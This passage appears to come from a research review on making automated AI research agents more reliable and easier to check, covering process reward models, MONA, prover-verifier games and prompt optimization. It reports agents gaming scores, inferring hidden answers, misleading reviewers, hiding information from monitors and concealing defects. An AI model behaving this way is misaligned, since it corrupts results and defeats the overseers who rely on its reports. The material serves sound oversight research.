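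Other work is more favourable to structure. In *Structure Liberates* (2026), a coding agent produced work that was better grounded and more likely to run when it followed plans with eight stages of research. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that checks each stage against a scoring guide, and its experiments suggest that reliability depends on how the system coordinates its agents as well as on the underlying model. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) accepts that built-in structure can make agents more reliable and their research easier to follow, but adds that it makes it hard to tell how much of a result is due to the agent. An overseer who sees an orderly record from such a system may therefore be seeing order imposed by the scaffold.

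### Choosing the direction but not the steps

A developer can also tell agents where to start and leave the steps to them. Wen and colleagues gave each of their nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or changing how much weight each training example gets. This team improved faster and reached a higher score than nine agents with no assigned directions. The undirected agents soon converged on a few similar approaches, although they still scored almost three times the human baseline.

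In development runs, agents did much worse when they started from more specific guidance, a large pool of detailed ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of the ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and agents that had committed to one kept using computing time on it after an early bad result, when they would otherwise have switched to something else.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether ideas from people would help. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small models out of ten faults, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. For each of three to five tests, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

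closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They then took the geometric mean of the n results, which is the nth root of their product. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scores zero, while one that closes 50% on all three scores 50%. Agents therefore could not do well by improving on one test and neglecting the others.

The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking. They also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then closed 65% of the gap in simulated conversations. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. These results are more encouraging for practical use than April's failed transfer, although the agents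 were working on a different problem.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

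Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from the human ideas. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully and try to improve it before they could abandon it. These runs did about as well as 30 in which agents chose their own direction. Giving the five agents in a team five different human ideas did not help either. To see why, the researchers sorted the methods for one fault into eight families and measured their variety by Shannon entropy:

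H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of recent methods that belong to family i. H is 0 bits when all the methods belong to the same family and 3 bits when they are spread evenly over all eight. Teams with five different ideas began at 1.9 bits, and teams that shared one idea began at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs H was near 0.4 bits for every kind of team.

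This seems to conflict with the April result, but the April study gave agents vague directions, while the August study gave them complete methods. August's agents also used a newer model, started from a shared literature survey, and worked on problems that already had well-known remedies. For flattery, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique. A human idea may add little when the agents already know of a promising approach. The result means that an overseer can choose the agents' starting ideas without an obvious loss of performance. But the agents' methods eventually narrowed to little more than one family whatever ideas they started from, so the overseer may have little control over which methods they end up with.

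### Keeping the results readable

In April, Wen and colleagues could still understand the methods of agents that had no set workflow, and checking those methods took far less time than inventing them would have. Most were simple and intuitive. One of the stranger ones kept only training examples whose labels fitted the way the strong model already grouped similar examples. The methods' complexity rose early in the runs, then levelled off while scores continued to rise.

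This evidence concerns finished methods, read by the experts who had designed the task. It does not show that an overseer could follow the trajectories that produced them. The researchers also expect that if developers optimise agents only for outcomes, the agents will produce ideas that are hard to verify, and science will then become "merely hill-climbing". They suggest training agents for legibility.

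The agents also raised their scores in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some used accidental patterns in the data, some kept the luckiest of many random starts, and some worked out hidden answers from the scores the server returned. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Their scores alone would not have distinguished them from honest entries, and Anthropic recommends that people inspect agents' methods as well as their results.

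Wen and colleagues point out that the agents' logs keep by default the failed ideas and settings that papers omit. Later agents could train on these logs, and people could search them before repeating a failed experiment. But the logs might lack the agents' reasons, and nobody can read 800 hours of them closely.

In August, Chen and colleagues restored some structure to make the work easier to check. Before training, the agent had to write a short paper with its motivation, at least five references, the training objective, the data and the settings, but no results. The software then froze the text. One monitor checked the code against the rules, and another rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper or the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the work. The paper later appeared unchanged beside the score. An agent working this way cannot do what the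 student did in the laboratory notebook and rewrite its hypothesis to fit the result.

The researchers did not run the same agents without the papers, so it is unknown how much this requirement hinders them. It may hinder them only a little, because the rule fixes what an agent must record before training, not how it arrives at an idea. Each training run was also short, so an agent that acted on a false assumption lost about half an hour. The requirement would probably be a greater hindrance where one experiment takes days and researchers need many informal trials before they can describe a method.

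The monitors could check a paper against its code, but they couldn't check its stated motivation against the agent's actual reason for choosing the method. Requiring documents also gives an agent the chance to tailor them to its reviewer. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer. One agent considered training data that closely resembled a test and wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the 39 became a method that the researchers reported. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because these attempts still tended to appear in the agents' reasoning, and warns that this may not be true of future models.

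### Making agents stay with a question

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied tended to drop an ambitious idea after one failed test. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tried a rule against doing this in Station, a simulated research community. Six agents running models from three companies chose their own questions, ran experiments, and published papers for one another to read. Each run lasted 300 ticks, with one turn per agent per tick.

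One agent became the Supervisor and could no longer run experiments or publish. After a short settling-in period, every other agent had to send it a proposal explaining why the question mattered and promising to work on it for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor held regular meetings and refused almost all early requests to change direction, but it was not allowed to suggest directions of its own. An agent under this rule can choose any sequence of steps, but it cannot abandon the question when the first steps fail.

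Every 50 ticks, each agent also had to review its work as an outside expert would. One of the eleven possible review prompts asked whether the work looked like what a human expert would do and told the agent to make its process more like a human researcher's.

Du and Chung gave Station the questions behind three published machine learning papers, withheld the findings and turned off web access. They had divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts, of which Station recovered 62.7% on average and the other systems 14% to 21%. Those systems also differed in their models and organisation, so this gap does not measure the effect of supervision.

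A better guide is a test on one of the three questions, whether a game-playing program makes plans. Removing both the Supervisor and the reviews reduced recovery from 75.8% to 57.9%, averaged over three runs of each version, and shortened the average project from 67.0 ticks to 55.5. The largest loss was in findings that built on earlier ones, such as changing the program's plan by altering its internal representation of that plan. Without the two mechanisms, agents more often stopped after finding such representations.

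Du and Chung did not test removing the Supervisor alone, so the improvement could come mostly from the reviews. One agent had been studying how the program kept track of walls, which never move. After feedback in the review that this had little to do with planning, the agent applied the same analysis to the boxes that the program had to push. Refusing a change of direction would not have produced that correction. Station had also recovered 61.2% of the findings by tick 100, so the remaining 200 ticks of persistence added very little.

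Persistence is useful only if the question is good. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details. The Supervisor was instructed to approve most first proposals and not to judge their novelty closely, so it could keep an agent working for 60 ticks on a question that an expert would have rejected at once.

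## Rewarding the research process as well as the result

A rule in a scaffold applies to an agent only while that scaffold is running. To make good procedure a habit, a developer can reward it during training. The developer must then choose who scores each step and what the score depends on, and consider how an agent could raise its score without working better.

### Scoring steps in school mathematics

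A process reward model is a language model that reads unfinished work and scores the latest step. Developers use its scores to choose among several attempts at a problem or to reward a model during training.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared this approach with training on final answers. They built two scoring models. The answer-based scorer learned from solutions in which every step was labelled according to whether the final answer was right. The step-based scorer learned from human labels. An annotator compared each solution with a reference and marked the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labelled steps from 1,560 solutions.

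To train a solver with the step-based scorer, the researchers had it write 96 versions of the next step, kept the one with the highest score, and continued this way until it reached an answer. They fine-tuned the solver on these solutions, so it learned to write steps that an annotator would probably accept. With the answer-based scorer, they kept the best of 96 complete solutions instead. Human raters later checked the solvers' correct answers for faulty steps. In the results below, every solver also used a scorer to choose its final answer from 96 attempts.

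| How the solver learned | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Answer-based scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then right final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions, then answer-based scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then step-based scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The solver that learned only from right answers was the most likely to reach them through a faulty step. Imitating human solutions first removed most of these faults, which is good evidence that imitation can improve a process and not just its appearance. But the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% figure falls to 2.1% if both raters had to object to a step, and rises to 22.8% if one objection was enough.

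The answer-based scorer was trained only on answer labels, yet its scores surprisingly agreed more closely with people's step labels than with the answer labels. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be due to their dataset.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues extended human labelling with a much larger dataset, PRM800K. According to *MM-PRM* (2025), such expert labels are of high quality but costly, slow to collect and hard to scale. Many later developers let a program estimate the labels. The program starts from a given step, has a model finish the solution several times, and calculates

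step score = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations

If six of eight continuations from a step succeed, the step scores 0.75. But a model can recover from a wrong step, so a high score doesn't prove that the step was right. The scorer can also have flaws, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on the scores may learn to exploit those flaws.

### A scorer that runs the code

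Data analysis is closer to research than school mathematics is, but scorers built for mathematics do badly at it. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that these scorers miss mistakes that produce no error message. In one run, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map of deforestation. The program ran and saved a picture without the zone, but the scorer marked the step correct. The scorers also often gave low marks to useful exploration, such as guessing a column name and learning about the file from the resulting error message, even when the run ended with the right answer.

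Qiu and colleagues built a scorer called DataPRM to avoid both problems. It works as follows:

1. DataPRM reads the trajectory so far, its own earlier verdicts and the new step.
2. It writes and runs code to check what the step did, and can ask other models about documents or images.
3. It gives 1 to a sound step that advances the work, 0.5 to a mistake the agent can learn from and correct, and 0 to an error that leads to a dead end.

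A step's score is G/2 + I/2, where G is 1 if the step makes progress and I is 1 if it reveals something about the data. A failed guess at a column name makes no progress, but it earns 0.5 for the information it reveals. Researchers explore in much the same way, by learning from guesses that fail.

A language model labelled DataPRM's training examples, guided by categories of error that people had checked. Its labels matched human ones in 86 of 100 spot checks. To train an agent, Qiu and colleagues combined the step scores with the outcome:

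total reward = (1 − β) × outcome + β × average step score

They set β to 0.5, which gives the outcome and the average step score equal weight. If DataPRM's score for the last step disagreed with the outcome, they replaced that score with the outcome. Suppose a four-step run reaches the right answer with scores of 1, 0.5, 1 and 1. Its total reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.875, or about 0.94. A run that reaches the same answer by luck, with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, gets about 0.63. A reward based only on the outcome would give both runs 1.

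The agent trained this way answered 78.73% of questions correctly on one data-analysis test and 64.84% on another, and beat a version trained on outcomes alone. It also kept exploring. The entropy of the model's choices fell to about 0.12 after 200 steps of outcome-only training, and the reward stopped rising. With step scores, entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept rising. The chance of at least one right answer in three attempts rose only for the agent with step scores. Rewarding the process can therefore counter some of the narrowing that outcome training causes.

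With an averaged score, however, an agent could make up for a bad step by adding easy good ones, since one worthless step lowers the total by 0.125 in a four-step run but by only 0.05 in a ten-step run. The researchers also left out tasks that involve training models, such as the leaf classifier, and did not test whether people found the trajectories easier to follow.

In a separate test, a flawed scorer did worse when it had more attempts to choose from. A mathematics scorer with 72 billion parameters selected answers to difficult data questions, and its accuracy fell from 31.3% to 29.1% when the number of attempts rose from eight to 16, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong attempts that look right. DataPRM has only 4 billion parameters, but its accuracy rose from 39.8% to 40.9%.

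### Step judgements from final verdicts

DataPRM's labels still required a strong model and some human work. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge without step labels. The judge reads a finished solution, reasons about it, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on whether the whole solution is right. Its reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. Training makes everything the judge wrote in successful attempts more likely, including the step marks. If checking steps helps the judge reach the right verdict, it learns to check them better.

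Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised a small judge model's score for finding the first error in mathematical solutions from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. An earlier scorer trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5, although it used a different underlying model. The judge's written reasoning was essential to the improvement. In a test with a related model, training added 13.9 points when the model reasoned before giving its labels, but only 0.7 when it gave them immediately.

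The gains were much smaller on agents' trajectories. The same judge's accuracy at finding the first bad step rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues explain the difference with an inequality:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is how much the judge's written reasoning (Z) reveals about which steps are correct (Y), beyond what the judge understood before writing (R). On the right, H(D | R) is how uncertain the outcome (D) is before the judge reasons. Pₑ is the judge's error rate, and H_b(Pₑ) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with that probability. H(D | Y, R) is how uncertain the outcome would remain if the judge knew which steps were correct.

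Suppose a solution is equally likely to be right or wrong before the judge reasons, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the judge errs 10% of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits. In mathematics, knowing which steps are correct almost determines whether the solution is right, so little else is subtracted, and the reasoning must contain at least about 0.53 bits of information about the steps. For an agent, knowing which steps are correct might still leave the outcome uncertain, with an 80% chance of success, which is 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Subtracting that too gives −0.19, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

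Agents often fail because of something they did not do. They gather too little evidence, skip a necessary action or explore unproductively, and they can make these mistakes without taking an invalid step. In the leaf classifier search, every training run works as intended, but the agent never checks the winning classifier on new photographs. A judge that marks steps one by one may miss this.

A judge can also learn to guess the outcome without reasoning. One weaker model quickly got better at final verdicts, but its marks for the steps improved only briefly and then got worse. The inequality allows for this, because such a judge has no need to write about the steps. This kind of training may become less reliable as models become able to do more without writing it out.

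### Stopping later payoffs from rewarding earlier steps

Even with good step scores, an agent can take a step merely because it makes a later score easier to earn. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method designed at Google DeepMind to remove this incentive, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The method puts Ought's argument from foresight into practice by having an overseer judge each step before anyone sees where it leads.

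Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent in situation sᵢ to choose the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

Here r is the reward for a step, E is an expected value, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Everything in the brackets comes after the action, so training strengthens an early step that leads to a high reward later. MONA replaces the brackets with the overseer's approval:

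rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The immediate reward is rᴵ, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only because the overseer thinks each step is worth taking.

Suppose an agent chooses the photographs that will test the leaf classifier and then trains the classifier. A fair set makes a high score harder to reach than an easy set does. With γ = 1, and no immediate reward other than approval, the choice of photographs has these values:

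| Choice | Approval | Later score | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair set | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Easy set | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours the easy set even though the overseer slightly prefers the fair one. MONA leaves the later score out of the calculation for this step. If the overseer misses the difference and gives both sets 0.8, ordinary training still favours the easy set, while MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer it. MONA's protection therefore works even when the overseer doesn't detect the trick, and fails only if the overseer mistakenly rates the easy set higher.

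Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a language model that wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. They told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. They rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem, and rewarded the code for the share of those tests it passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With the same two rewards, MONA produced a model that earned less reward but wrote better code. Research agents can do something similar when they build an evaluation and then grade themselves with it, as Huang and colleagues observed.

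MONA loses some performance, because an agent trained this way will earn less measured reward almost by definition. It cannot learn a brilliant plan whose value the overseer fails to see. Byrnes described this drawback, which is serious for exploration. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the loss was too great for existing systems and advised developers to rely on better monitoring.

MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as hardcoding the expected answers, so developers have to keep steps small enough to judge. An agent may also have learned to cheat elsewhere in its training.

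MONA's effect depends on where the approval comes from. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, which passed the information on without triggering the monitor. MONA prevented this when approval came from a judge's forecast. The hidden signal returned when the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and based approval on the score of its decision.

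*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) treats how to construct approval as an open problem, because approval that depends fully on results turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. The automatic step scores used in mathematics have this flaw, since they measure how often a step leads to a right answer. DataPRM's training also lets later rewards affect earlier steps, because the total reward for a run strengthens or weakens all of its steps together.

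### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic have suggested training research agents for legibility. OpenAI had already tried training for legibility in mathematics, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first trained a model only to get right answers to school problems. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

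The researchers then set up a game between a large "prover", which writes solutions, and a much smaller "verifier", which estimates whether they are right. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from provers in earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised two roles. As a helpful prover, it earned reward for solutions that were right and convinced the verifier. As a sneaky prover, it earned reward for solutions that were wrong and still convinced the verifier.

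The version that worked best centred the verifier's scores so that each batch averaged 0. A solution with a positive score v earned v if it suited the prover's role and −v if it did not. Any other solution earned −1, so the prover had to score above average before its role affected the reward.

The sneaky role improves the verifier by exposing it to new tricks each round, and sneaky provers generally took longer to find each new trick. The helpful prover learned to write solutions whose correctness a limited reader could confirm. People also became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's work, even though no person had scored that work during training.

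By the end of training, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and correct much more often. They were correct less often than those of the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". The method worked with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. Training was unstable with a much smaller verifier, and with one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

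*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes avoiding the tax by splitting the work between a solver and a translator. The solver, which is no longer trained, finds the answer, and the translator learns to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. Accuracy does not drop, and the solutions look more legible, but people have not yet tested them.

Both methods need problems with known answers, which are rare in research. They also help a reader check whether a solution is right, but not learn how the model found it. That may be enough for a mathematical proof, but a research result depends partly on how many analyses the agent tried first. A clear translation of the final analysis could omit that number, as the student's rewritten notebook did.

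### When training rewards the reasoning text

The main objection to all such training is that a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good can learn to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving, as Baker and colleagues found in 2025. Some methods create more pressure to hide intentions than others.

DataPRM puts some pressure on an agent to report its work accurately. It reads the agent's reasoning along with the code and its results. Because it also runs its own checks, an agent can't easily earn credit for work it didn't do. But no check on the data can show whether the agent gave its real reason for a step. The judge that Fan and colleagues trained puts no pressure on an agent until someone uses its scores as rewards.

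MONA removes the benefit of hiding something now for a later payoff, as the loan experiment shows. An agent can still gain immediate approval by impressing the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues would let agents explain their proposals first, but they note that this makes cheating within a step more likely.

Prover-verifier games create the most pressure to mislead, since they directly reward text for being convincing. Training with a sneaky prover helps the verifier resist tricks, but only those the prover has found. Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating a model's chain of thought from its proof of correctness. Using a translator does much the same because the solver's own reasoning is not rewarded, so that reasoning becomes no more legible but is under no more pressure to mislead.

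### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Bakker and Anwar try to make reasoning more informative without scoring how it looks. For each prompt x, a model writes n chains of thought, z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. A chain earns a high reward if it makes its own output o much more likely than the other chains do:

reward = (1/|o|) × [log π(o | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(o | x, zₖ))]

Here π is the probability the model gives to the output, and |o| is the output's length in tokens. Suppose there are four chains and a one-token output. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the others, the average is 0.275 and the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If all four chains are so vague that the output has a probability of 0.3 after each one, the reward is zero. On average, this reward estimates mutual information, which is how much the reasoning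 reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals.

Training uses no monitor, so the model does not learn what a particular monitor looks for. The model could still develop a code in which harmless words stand for particular outputs. To discourage this, the researchers penalise changes to the outputs that follow from a given chain of thought. They also concentrate training on the least informative chains, because average informativeness can improve while the worst chains stay the same.

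They tested the method on models whose reasoning had become less useful in three different ways:

- In the first case, a length penalty had shortened a model's reasoning. On science questions, the new training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability, as judged by another model, and kept 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24%.
- In the second case, a coding model had learned to pass visible tests dishonestly while evading a monitor. Its rate of cheating fell from 86% to 27%, and the share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37%. The monitor's false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.
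- In the third case, invented documents had taught a customer-service model to conceal product defects, and had told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Denials of known defects fell from 56% to 25%, and the monitor caught 93% of those that remained, up from 39%.

Longer reasoning does not explain the last two results. When the researchers simply rewarded length, the monitor caught 3.9% of the coding model's cheating and 39% of the false denials. Without the penalty, the monitor caught more of the coding model's cheating, but false alarms rose to 20% and the model solved fewer problems honestly.

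Much of the improvement came from changes in behaviour. The coding model wrote correct programs more than four times as often, apparently because honest reasoning predicts an honest program well. This is welcome, but a developer who wants a misbehaving model to reveal itself cannot assume that the improvement came only from greater openness. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating.

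Bakker and Anwar do not yet know whether the gains would last if the model were trained further or adapted to evade monitoring. They tested single answers, and extending the method to long agent runs would take a lot of compute because it has to compare many alternative outputs. An agent could also earn a good reward by giving information about its output without giving a reason for it. For example, a research agent that writes "train on larger images next" makes its next action easy to predict, even if it never says what led it to suspect the image size.

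### Putting what was learned into a prompt

All these methods store what a model learns in its weights, which people cannot read. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, leave the weights alone and improve the model's written instructions, using an existing program called GEPA:

1. A model attempts a batch of tasks with the current instructions.
2. A stronger model reads the attempts and their rewards, and rewrites the instructions.
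3. The first model tries the same batch again. If its average reward improves, GEPA adds the new instructions to a pool.
4. GEPA picks a promising set from the pool and repeats the process. It finally returns the set with the highest average reward on separate tasks.

The researchers used three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. One rewarded the model for following wrong hints in multiple-choice questions. Another rewarded it for agreeing with delusional beliefs, but only when the user seemed to trust AI. The third involved word puzzles. When asked to criticise its own answers, the model could impress a grader by not doing so.

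When a model cheated often, its optimized instructions usually described the trick in detail. Models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned their tricks less consistently in their chains of thought. Developers can also edit the optimized instructions. When another model deleted the lines about cheating, cheating fell and performance on the intended task improved.

The design of the comparison favours prompts in some ways. Biddulph and Carroll chose tricks that a model can carry out without written reasoning, so the model had little reason to mention them in its chain of thought. They expect prompts and chains of thought to be about equally revealing for more complicated cheating. In most runs, they also asked the stronger model to look for ways to cheat, although prompts seemed to be more revealing even without this request.

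Instructions suit research procedure because a laboratory manual is also a set of instructions. An overseer could read that an agent should test its main assumption before full training, and could also find a line telling it to choose an easy validation set. But a prompt can hold only a limited amount, and in two of the three tasks no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll recommend combining prompt optimization with reinforcement learning. They show that a model trained by reinforcement learning can serve as a teacher, with the optimizer writing down the tricks it uses.

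Their method edits the instructions only after optimization has finished, so it avoids most of the pressure to conceal that would come from rewarding instructions for looking harmless. If a developer instead rejected suspicious instructions during the search, the search might favour instructions that produce the same behaviour indirectly. The researchers saw a few prompts that already did this.

Optimized instructions can also omit a bad habit that the model already has. In an early version of the word puzzles, the model rarely criticised its own answers regardless of its instructions, so the optimizer didn't have to add an instruction against self-criticism.
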